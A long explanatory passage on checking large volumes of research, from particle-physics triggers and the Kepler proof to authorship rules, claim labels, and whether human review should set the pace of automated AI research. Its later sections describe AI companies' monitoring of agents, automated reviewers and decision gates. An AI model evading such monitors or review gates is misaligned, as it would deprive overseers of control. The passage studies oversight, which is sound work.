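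Rejected events are deleted permanently, so nobody can know what the triggers have lost. The CMS Collaboration (2024) acknowledges in *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* that high energy thresholds may discard signs of light, weakly interacting particles. CMS now keeps a short summary of some events it would otherwise discard. In 2018 it saved about five times as many events this way as in its standard stream, with 4% of the data. It also stores some full events on tape until it has the computing power to process them.

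A theorist may also propose a particle after the data have been collected, too late to write a trigger for it. CMS has therefore added two programs, trained on zero-bias data to recognize ordinary events, that select events only because they look unusual. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the programs selected more than four billion events in 2024. Physicists have yet to search those events for new particles.

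The CMS experiment has tested five methods of searching its recorded data for unusual events. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal. One type of method picked out the top quark, a known particle, without being set up to look for it. That is better evidence that the method works than a search that finds nothing, since a method that doesn't work may also find nothing.

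### A proof that exhausted twelve referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that twelve referees worked on it for years before they quit from exhaustion. The full proof appeared in print nearly eight years after it was submitted.

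*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that referees checked many individual claims in the original proof and found every one essentially correct, but never certified the whole proof. Such results would be encouraging for a set of separate experiments, but they are weaker evidence for a proof because its steps depend on one another.

Frustrated by the delay, Hales started a project to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could check. An international group finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can recheck the main part in about five hours, but the largest calculation takes about 5,000 processor hours.

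The group corrected hundreds of small errors and found a more significant one in the most technically difficult part of the proof. The conjecture is true, but the group can't claim to have verified the 1998 proof, because they formalised a thoroughly rewritten version. They also checked one calculation in a different proof assistant and translated the result by hand, which Hales calls the weakest link in the project.

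OpenAI's agents formalised and checked their Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. This isn't directly comparable with the 20 work years (about 40,000 hours of labour) for Hales's proof, because the proofs are different and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many agents may have worked in parallel. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that OpenAI's run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars, though OpenAI's own computing may have cost nearer one million. At an assumed $100,000 a year, 20 work years would cost $2 million. Formalising a proof now takes far less time and human labour than it did for Hales, but formalising a very large one may still be expensive.

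Hales's group also gave lemmas random seven-letter codes that appear in both the text and the formal proof, so a reader can find the formal version of a given step. Such codes would also help readers of agents' proofs. Keeping the text and the formal proof aligned took considerable effort. The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, by contrast, contain different arguments.

### A hundred thousand people sorting galaxies

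By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly 900,000 galaxies that astronomers wanted to sort by shape, mainly into spirals and ellipticals. One team had sorted through about 48,000 by eye. Other astronomers selected galaxies by stand-ins for shape, such as colour, and so missed some galaxies of the right shape.

The Galaxy Zoo website asked the public to classify galaxies. Volunteers read a short tutorial and had to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that about 100,000 people then made more than 40 million classifications, or about 38 per galaxy. The volunteers' classifications agreed well with those of professional astronomers on galaxies that both groups had classified.

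Spreading the work among many people greatly increased the total amount of work. If each classification took five seconds (an illustrative figure), 40 million would take about 28 work years. Only about a third of the galaxies met the project's standard for a confident classification, which was agreement among at least 80% of the votes.

The volunteers also shared a bias that more votes could not remove. They confidently classified 18,471 spirals as anticlockwise and 17,100 as clockwise, a difference far too large to be chance. If the excess were real, the universe would favour one direction. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008) tested this in another *Galaxy Zoo* paper by showing volunteers mirror images of some of the galaxies. Mirroring would have turned a real anticlockwise excess into a clockwise one, but volunteers still saw more anticlockwise spirals. When the researchers counted only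 galaxies classified confidently both before and after mirroring, they found 739 in each direction.

The cause could have been human perception or the website's design. The researchers didn't need to know which, or the true direction of any galaxy, because they knew how the answers should change when they flipped the picture.

Correcting for distance was harder. Distant galaxies look smaller and fainter, which hides their spiral arms. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (2010) corrects for this by assuming that galaxies of the same size and brightness have the same mix of shapes at every distance in the survey. If the mix really changed over time, the correction would remove part of that change too. A similar correction in a later survey, described in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), went too far on two questions and reversed the trend it was meant to remove.

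Software now does much of the work of classifying galaxies. For the Euclid space telescope, 9,976 volunteers classified 114,000 galaxies, and a model trained on their answers helped produce a catalogue of 380,111, according to *Euclid* (2026). The model predicts how volunteers would vote, so it may well reproduce any bias they share. In another survey, described in *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025), the model could classify the easier galaxies so that volunteers could work on the harder and more interesting ones.

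### Drone video

The US military's drones produced video faster than analysts could study it. The New York Times reported in January 2010 that Air Force drones had collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan the year before, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Watching it all once would take about 100 people a year of full-time work. Analysts may also have to review old footage again whenever someone asks a new question about it.

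In April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a team that became known as Project Maven. Its first task was to use computer vision to automate or assist with part of the analysis of drone video. The number of hours recorded doesn't show how many went unwatched or what analysts missed as a result. To find out, someone would have to watch a random sample of the unwatched footage closely.

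Software that misses a truck in one frame of video may find it in the next, but if it can't recognise that kind of truck, it will probably miss it in every frame. Missing one of many passing trucks may do little harm when analysts are studying traffic, but missing a person near a target could be fatal.

### What carries over to research by agents

| Response | What it relied on | Where agents' research has it |
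|---|---|---|
| Discarding | A known signal | Searches with a reliable score, such as the speed of a program |
| Formalising | A formal language for the claim | Mathematics, and theories with explicit assumptions |
| Spreading the work | A task that people can learn in minutes | Narrow checks, such as whether a table matches the logs |
| Automating | Tolerance for misses | Early exploration that nobody has built on |

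Unlike the collider, a laboratory can keep all of its agents' results, along with the code, because write-ups take up little storage. A team can ignore most of the results at first and return to them when it has a better idea of what to look for. The results it reads at random, in addition to those its triage selects, serve the same purpose as zero-bias events.

Formalising helps with the largest share of the work in mathematics, yet fewer than half of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had a Lean proof of the main result. Spreading the work among more people is harder still, because judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion can take years of training, while someone can learn to recognise a spiral galaxy from a few examples. Asking narrow questions makes some of the judging easier, as it did for the junior reviewers of clinical trials, but somebody still has to decide whether the answers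 together show that the result is sound.

The mirror test could have wider uses. For example, a laboratory could give an AI reviewer two versions of a write-up comparing two methods, with the methods' names swapped throughout in one version. A reviewer that judges only the evidence should switch which name it favours. If it favours the same name both times, it is biased, whichever method is better. The test wouldn't show whether the reviewer can find errors, but it doesn't require an expert to establish the right answer.

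The comparison is weaker when research results differ in kind. Physicists can measure how well a trigger catches muons from Z bosons and expect similar performance on the next ones, provided the detector and beam conditions haven't changed much. An AI agent may produce a proof one day and a study of catalysts the next, and a reviewer's record on one is weak evidence of how well they will judge the other. Each kind of work needs its own audit, and a team may have too few examples of each to learn much.

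Unlike collisions or galaxies, research results also build on one another. If 1% of the labels in a galaxy catalogue are wrong, astronomers can often allow for that when they calculate averages. But if a research result depends on 50 earlier ones, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error that would overturn the later one, the chance that at least one contains such an error is about 39%.

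Few results depend completely on 50 others, and later work sometimes exposes an earlier error, for example when an experiment fails because of it. But an error rate that would be acceptable in a catalogue can be far too high for results that much later work will rely on, which is a good reason to review those results first.

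## What a researcher's signature certifies

Someone who builds on 50 earlier results can't check them all, so they have to rely on the people who signed them off. A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded statement that a piece of work may be used, such as an author's name on a paper or a programmer's approval of a code change. It can mean at least four things:

- *I read it.* This describes what the signer did, and it is false if they didn't do it.
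- *I judge it correct.* This is an opinion, which can be honest and still wrong.
- *I vouch for the process that produced it.* The signer trusts the people or methods involved, which can be reasonable even if this particular result is wrong.
- *I will answer for it.* This is a promise, and a person can keep it without having read a line.

When mathematicians worked out proofs by hand, one signature could carry all four meanings, because nobody could produce a proof without understanding it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies, describes this norm in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026): authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

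When an AI agent writes a proof, the work that an author's signature used to cover can be split among several people and a program. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. The employee couldn't judge whether the proof of this result was correct. Mathematicians read and condensed it, reviewers looked for gaps, and the program Lean checked a formal version.

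An expert can also judge a proof correct before reading it closely. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved a theorem in 2016 and left a stronger version open. OpenAI's model later produced a claimed proof of that version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the new proof is correct because it supposedly has a Lean formalisation, and adds that he will need time to digest it. Because he explains what his opinion is based on, readers can judge how much weight to give it much better than they could from a signature alone.

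### Trusting work that others have checked

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of trust in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even if A has never seen B's evidence and couldn't understand it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If they had refused to trust one another, they would have known less, because none of them could have done the experiment alone.

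Author lists have grown since then. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. Most of these authors can't have checked the whole analysis. Their names mainly mean that they contributed to the experiment and trust how the teams work, including their internal review of drafts before submission.

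Hardwig's argument requires that somebody in the chain has the evidence. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine based on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere. The World Health Organization paused part of a major trial because of it. One of the study's four authors ran Surgisphere. When the company refused to let independent auditors see the full data, the other three retracted the paper, within two weeks of its publication. They had put their names to an analysis of records they could not verify.

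The same failure could easily happen with agents. A researcher signs because an AI reviewer passed the work, while the people who set up the AI reviewer assume that the researcher reads what it passes, so each trusts a check that nobody made. In a later paper, Hardwig also stressed that trusting an expert means relying on their honesty as well as their competence. An agent's honesty is hard to assess, but an audited error rate can still give a researcher good reasons to accept a result unread. A researcher who signs on that basis vouches only for the process.

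### Auditors, engineers and mortgage documents

For more than a century, company auditors have signed for work they haven't fully checked. An auditor's opinion gives *reasonable assurance*, meaning high but not absolute assurance, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditors test the company's own controls and samples of its transactions. They are responsible for the audit, while the company's managers remain responsible for the accounts. An auditor who finds a problem can qualify the opinion, and one who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

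An auditor checks a sample of a company's transactions and gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole. A laboratory could sign off a batch of agents' results in a similar way, by stating how many it read, how it chose them and what error rate it can rule out. This would be honest, but of limited use to someone who needs only one of the results, because a low average error rate doesn't show that a particular result is right.

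An engineer's seal certifies more than a researcher's signature does. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that concern subjects in which they lack competence, or that weren't prepared under their direction and control. Engineers don't have to draw the plans themselves, but they must have been in a position to change any part of them.

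Engineers can also lose their licences over drawings they seal. In 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held them up had doubled the load on a connection, and the engineering firm had approved the change without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers, including Jack Gillum, the head of the firm, who had sealed the drawings and left the detailed checking to a colleague.

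The American mortgage scandal of 2010 shows what happens when people sign to certify facts they haven't checked. To repossess a home in many states, a lender had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is about one a minute in a full-time job. He had not checked most of what they contained. The press called such employees *robo-signers*, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

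The lenders argued that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. Even if the lenders were right, the sworn statements were false, because they described a check that nobody had made. A judge who relied on them could not tell the careful cases from the careless ones. Auditors also leave most transactions unread, but they disclose in their reports that they worked from samples.

### Blame without control

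The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had unreliable speed readings, but much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

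A junior researcher told to sign off on all 40 of the hypothetical team's daily experiments would be in the same position. If one experiment turned out to be wrong, the laboratory could point to the signature, even though the researcher could not have read them all, however careful they were.

Someone should still answer for agents' work, because people who expect blame have a reason to check it or to refuse to sign. But this works only if they have time to read, access to the code and logs, and the authority to refuse without being punished. The rule on engineers' seals requires an engineer to have control of the work before accepting liability for it. If a laboratory can't give its signers that control, the person who decided how much to check, usually someone more senior, should sign for the process.

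Naito objects that an accountable person who approves work based on an unverified AI reviewer's assessment is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. The objection is much weaker once auditors have measured how many errors the AI reviewer misses. It still applies if the signer lets others believe that a person read the work.

### What authorship rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes the authorship rules that many medical journals follow. An author must meet all four of its conditions:

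- a substantial contribution to designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or critically reviewing its content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates questions about its accuracy

Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts of the work, and have confidence in the integrity of those contributions. The ICMJE therefore accepts Hardwig's kind of trust between people but doesn't extend it to AI. A chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work. The human authors must disclose its use, review its output carefully and take responsibility for that output.

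Under these rules, research that agents do almost alone may have no eligible author. If someone types one sentence and an agent does the rest, the agent can't be an author and the person may not have contributed enough to be one. Someone who checks the analysis closely and interprets the results could probably qualify, so in practice the rules require much of the work that people no longer have time to do.

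In 2025, the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML let authors use language models but held them responsible for everything in their papers. The 2026 rules of a third conference, ICLR, also required authors to disclose such use. None of these rules requires an author to have made a particular discovery. An author who has read little of a paper can still promise to answer for it, so the promise alone doesn't ensure that anyone checks the paper. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. An author could have found most of those references by looking them up.

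Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science, found no consensus among mathematicians on credit and disclosure by late October 2026. One group of geometers had told doctoral students to verify every AI-generated result themselves. *Authorship in the AI Age* discusses a bound that OpenAI's model found and that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon improved. Mathematicians often merge such papers, but the post's writer could suggest no better byline for a merged paper than Sawin and OpenAI. A company can answer for a paper by paying for corrections, but somebody still has to understand the argument well enough to make them.

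After more than 600 people answered its survey, AGMAI recommended separate routes for results that a person understands and results that nobody yet does. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should deposit it in a repository it doesn't control, together with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also search the literature for earlier ideas and help pay for efforts to understand the result. This second route avoids the missing-author problem because nobody has to claim they did an author's work when they didn't.

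### Names attached to OpenAI's announcements

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it, agreed to organise an independent review. They explained their role in an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, and warned colleagues that "our names may appear in connection with that release". According to the Czech site SMARTmania, they stressed that their involvement did not certify the result, and Williams said they had received no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement.

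They had good reason to be explicit, because a reader who sees the hypothesis's inventors named beside a claim that it is false may well assume that they have checked the proof. In fact, they had agreed to help other people check it. Paturi told AFP, in an interview published as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that a company's announcement can't replace the community's assessment. Nearly two weeks after the release, the experts had still not given a verdict, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

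AGMAI had objected to such arrangements the day before the announcement. It advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians receive results and present them to the community, because this leads to unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation, where a result gains credibility from the people associated with it before they have judged it. It suggested instead independent repositories, Lean proofs, information on how the company chose its problems, and funding for the people who check and explain the results. OpenAI acknowledged that giving results to a limited circle could disadvantage other researchers, according to Inc. Russia.

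Choosing experts early also has benefits, since a result published to everyone may have no one in particular to read it. The three theorists asked OpenAI to publish the paper and its Lean version at once, and it did, so anyone could start checking. But the physicists who received OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory kept the proof private at first, and AGMAI called for its immediate release.

The physicists later released the Lean code with an assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, says the released proof covers much less than OpenAI's press release, which also claimed results on quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model of particle physics. Some headlines nevertheless presented the physicists as affirming the result. If the post is right, the physicists may have described their own work accurately and still lent credibility to claims they hadn't assessed.

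AGMAI could lend its reputation in the same way, since it formed after OpenAI approached some of its members. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) answered such suspicions by saying that the group takes no money from AI companies and has accepted no limits on its public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. AGMAI also states that it has no power over the companies' decisions and that the companies remain responsible for them.

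### Labelling each claim

Each claim in a paper could carry a label showing how it has been checked, instead of one signature covering the whole paper. AGMAI already recommends a simple version of this, in which companies state how much of each proof has been formalised. A fuller system might use four labels.

| Label | What it supports | How a reader might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked | The formal statement follows from its definitions | The claim as worded in the paper is true |
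| AI-reviewed | An AI reviewer with a known detection rate found no remaining error | An expert would agree |
| Sampled | The error rate in the whole batch is probably below a stated limit | Someone checked this claim |
| Read by a person | A named person examined it to a stated depth | It is correct |

The proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why labels must be exact. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound than the one in the paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, so "machine-checked" would be accurate for the main conclusion but not for the bound printed in the paper.

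A conclusion that depends on several labelled results also needs its own label, which should reflect its weakest support. Suppose a conclusion depends on a machine-checked theorem with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an AI-reviewed calculation with a 5% chance and an unread summary of earlier work with a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the conclusion has about a 15% chance of resting on at least one error. A reader who notices only the theorem's label would be far too confident in the conclusion.

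The main objection is that readers will ignore or misread labels, and some evidence supports this. Experiments cited by Naito found that labelling a text as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether or not it was true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false news headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the false headlines without them as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. A reader of research might similarly assume that a claim without a label is safe. Labelling every claim, even if only as "unchecked", should reduce that problem, though a page full of labels would be easier to ignore.

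These experiments used news and short texts. Researchers deciding whether to build on a result have more reason to look closely than those readers did. A laboratory could test this by planting errors in unchecked claims and seeing whether readers who are shown the labels find more of the errors. Even if most people ignored the labels, software could use them to find every later result that depends on an unchecked claim.

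Labels would also need to name the checker and its version. After Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents repaired their faulty checking program, some bounds no longer passed, and anyone using those bounds would have needed to know that the "machine-checked" labels had been withdrawn.

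## Should human review set the pace of automated AI research?

A team that labels its unchecked results must still decide whether to use them. This decision matters most in research on AI itself, because an accepted result can change the agents that produce later results. If a company makes an error in how it trains or tests its models, that error can end up in the system that does, and perhaps reviews, its later research, whereas an error in a catalysis paper may mislead a few other chemists.

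### What AI companies disclose about their own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5.

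The index is self-reported and based on the company's records, such as Slack messages. It also doesn't show how much finished work people read, since a person could supervise by examining everything closely or by glancing at a summary.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is roughly 21,000 blocked decisions. A second system examines transcripts of the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

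The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, so those 50 transcripts don't measure how much research people review. An agent that behaves perfectly can still report a faulty experiment. Code goes through a separate check. Anthropic says an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the errors behind past incidents on claude.ai. That would have been a real gain, because the checks in place at the time had missed those errors. But the company gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't say how many changes a person also reads.

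OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If researchers spent a quarter of an eight-hour day reviewing agents' work, they would have about 39 minutes to review each agent-workday. The comparison is rough, because an agent's eight hours may contain far more work than a person's, or consist mostly of waiting for a program to finish.

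OpenAI also says that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Someone was therefore following those tasks at some point, but steering an agent during a task is different from reviewing its result. People may have read the results of the other tasks closely afterwards, or not at all. The company wants to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. For now, OpenAI says, people judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It doesn't say how much of the underlying work they examine first.

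The most detailed outside evidence is a study METR published on 5 November, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which researchers still used mainly as an assistant. The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement.

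In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If everyone did work 12 times as fast but the company only doubled its pace, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45% of the process had not sped up. Human review or waiting for chips could account for some of that. The employees may also have overestimated their gains.

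METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a plausible reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell whether human review limits Anthropic's pace. In June the company called human code review a bottleneck. Either that bottleneck has since eased, or the models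 can improve quickly despite it.

### The argument for waiting

The case for letting human review set the pace has four premises:

1. Nobody should use unchecked results to shape later AI systems.
2. Checking these results adequately takes human judgement.
3. The human capacity to check them grows slowly.
4. Waiting for a check does less harm than using a result that contains an undetected error.

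If all four premises are true, a laboratory shouldn't use results faster than people can review them. The premises are more plausible for some results than for others, so the conclusion may hold for a change to a safety test but not for a change to a plotting script.

Researchers have always built on provisional results and corrected them later, so the first premise can seem too strict. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that trying to verify everything would stop research. Later correction works well when a code change slows a program down, since someone will probably notice and can undo it. It works less well when other results depend on the error. If each result feeds into two new ones the following week, an error found after one week has affected two later results, and one found after six weeks has affected 126. Later correction is least reliable when the error is in the test that should have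 revealed it. If a faulty evaluation gives unsafe models good scores, nobody looking at the scores will see a reason to correct anything.

A result can also pass its test and still fall short in practice. Anthropic had agents investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor (0%) and the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company that had adopted the method because of its score would have expected too much of it. Close reading might not have revealed the problem either, but a test on a larger model could have.

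This is one reason to doubt the second premise, that adequate checking takes human judgement. Gusev and Bernal Neira go further and argue that nothing a reviewer contributes comes from being human. Human readers, after all, miss about two-thirds of planted errors. Models may also be getting better at judging what to do next. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a work session in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But because Anthropic selected only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test can't show that the model has better judgement overall.

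Gusev and Bernal Neira still want people to keep control, for reasons that an error rate doesn't measure. A result can be dangerous because it is correct. When researchers redirected a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours. Someone also has to understand a field to notice that its most widely used models share a blind spot. If AI chooses the problems, it also sets the field's direction. A field that stops training experts can't quickly replace them. Shared blind spots are particularly worrying in AI research because the AI reviewer may be closely related to the model under development. A fault in the reviewer could carry over to the new model, and neither would detect it.

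A weaker form of the second premise therefore seems right. People have to do some of the checking, but they could audit an AI reviewer's verdicts instead of reading every result. A company that needed the same 600-hour audit as the invented team would have to repeat it for each new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Four people auditing full time would need nearly four weeks per model, so they might finish one audit shortly before the next model arrived. Human review would then limit how often the company could start relying on a new model, but not how many results it could use in between.

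Naito defends the third premise with a simple calculation. If the review load grows by a share *g* each year and capacity stays fixed, then doubling capacity once postpones overload by

ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years

A review load that grows 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, and one that quadruples every year doubles in six months. Hiring people at a steady rate helps for a while, but it can't permanently keep up with a load that grows by a constant percentage.

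Tools for reviewers should improve along with the agents, since the same models power both, but there is little sign so far that they reduce reading time as fast as output grows. At the company that doubled its output of pull requests, the median reviewer commented on about as many per month as before, despite much more automated help. If people still do the reading, better tools will probably reach a limit, because a person can absorb only so much in an hour. Tools that take over the reading might keep up indefinitely, but relying on them means giving up the second premise rather than refuting the third.

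Whether waiting does less harm than an undetected error depends on the length of the queue. Leaving aside the time spent reading, waiting is worthwhile when

probability of error × detection rate × harm from the error > days of waiting × cost of each day's delay

Suppose one result in ten contains an error, and reviewers find 30% of errors. Reviewing a result then prevents, on average, 3% of the harm an error would do. If each day of delay does one unit of harm, a two-day wait is worthwhile only if an error would do more than about 67 units. A 60-day wait is worthwhile only if an error would do more than 2,000. A laboratory that lets its review backlog grow therefore makes waiting harder to justify.

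Delaying research for human review can itself cause harm. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help with safety research and build defences against dangerous AI. A review queue would delay that work too. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a developer who holds back may only leave the work to a competitor who doesn't. But a company also loses time to its rivals if it bases a large training run on a faulty result. Competition makes waiting worse for the company but doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous system could do to everyone else, so it is a better argument for rules that bind all developers than for skipping review.

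### Limiting production, use or only consequential use

A laboratory could limit what its agents produce, which results anyone uses, or only those uses that would do serious or irreversible damage if a result were wrong. The table applies these three policies to the invented team, whose agents can finish 40 experiments a day and whose members can read 10.

| Policy | Finished per day | Used per day | Used unread |
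|---|---|---|---|
| Limit production | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Limit all use | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Limit consequential use | 40 | 40 | 30, for exploration only |

Limiting production keeps the review queue short but leaves the team fewer results to choose from. Agents and computing power may also move to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. One week at one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that a limit on one kind of research can redirect effort without reducing the total much.

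Limiting all use of unreviewed results is hard when agents work in long chains. An agent that plans an experiment around another agent's result has already used that result, perhaps minutes after it appeared. If a person had to read each result first, the agents would spend most of their time waiting. If the agents moved on to separate lines of work instead, the queue would grow and reviewers would be tempted to approve results without reading them.

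Limiting only consequential use, as Celik and Al-Hashimi's decision gates do, avoids much of this. Between gates, unverified ideas can circulate as long as everyone can see their status. If a later test contradicts a claim, everything that depends on it goes back to review. In AI research, the gates could include starting a large training run, changing an evaluation or a monitoring system, giving agents wider access, and releasing a model.

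Human review would still set the pace of these decisions:

decisions per month = results people can read per month / unread results behind each decision

The hypothetical team can read 200 experiments in 20 working days. If each decision depends on 20 unread experiments, the team can make 10 decisions in that time. If the agents explore for longer between gates, so that each decision depends on 100 unread experiments, the team can make only two. Careful readers could make more decisions by skipping any experiment that would not change the decision if its result were wrong.

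The four premises support this policy better than they support the other two. Gates cover the uses where an error would do the most harm and be hardest to correct, so the first and fourth premises are most plausible there. They are much weaker for exploratory work that the team can easily undo.

The main weakness of this policy is that a named person can open a gate by accepting the remaining uncertainty, and could do so every time. A company could at least record how often this happens and whether the same person also has a deadline to meet. OpenAI already leaves decisions to scale, pause or deploy a system to people. This resembles the policy in form, but how closely it does in practice depends on what those people read before they decide.

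### A cap on reviewers' hours

Naito's Flow-by-Flow proposal limits how much work enters review. He designed it for institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals. The institution fixes the total time its reviewers spend each week, say 100 hours. Reviewers take submissions in order, review each to the required depth and carry unfinished work over to the next week.

He cites a study of patent examiners as evidence that time pressure harms review. When a promotion reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

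Naito also wants to discourage submissions that take a long time to review. Software counts features such as pages and patent claims, and divides each count by the median from an earlier period. It raises any ratio below 1 to 1, then multiplies the ratios. With equal weights, a submission at twice the median on three features scores 8. One that is ten times the median on one feature and far below it on the others scores 10, because low counts don't offset high ones. If a submission scores too high, or its author has used up an allowance, a verified person has to spend their own time waiting before it enters the queue. Naito chose waiting over a fee because people have similar amounts of time but very different amounts of money.

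The cap keeps reviewers within their fixed hours, but it does not keep the backlog small. If the load doubles every year while the cap stays the same, the institution must eventually start halving the share it admits each year, or the queue will grow without limit. In simulations with assumed inputs, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This advantage disappeared in most of the simulations if the effect on load faded within about six years. Applicants do adapt to such rules. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applications contained fewer claims but protected about as much.

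Much of the design doesn't suit a laboratory. Naito limits it to institutions where anyone can submit work, and excludes those that control how much work comes in. A laboratory can start fewer agents, so it doesn't need to verify identities or make people wait.

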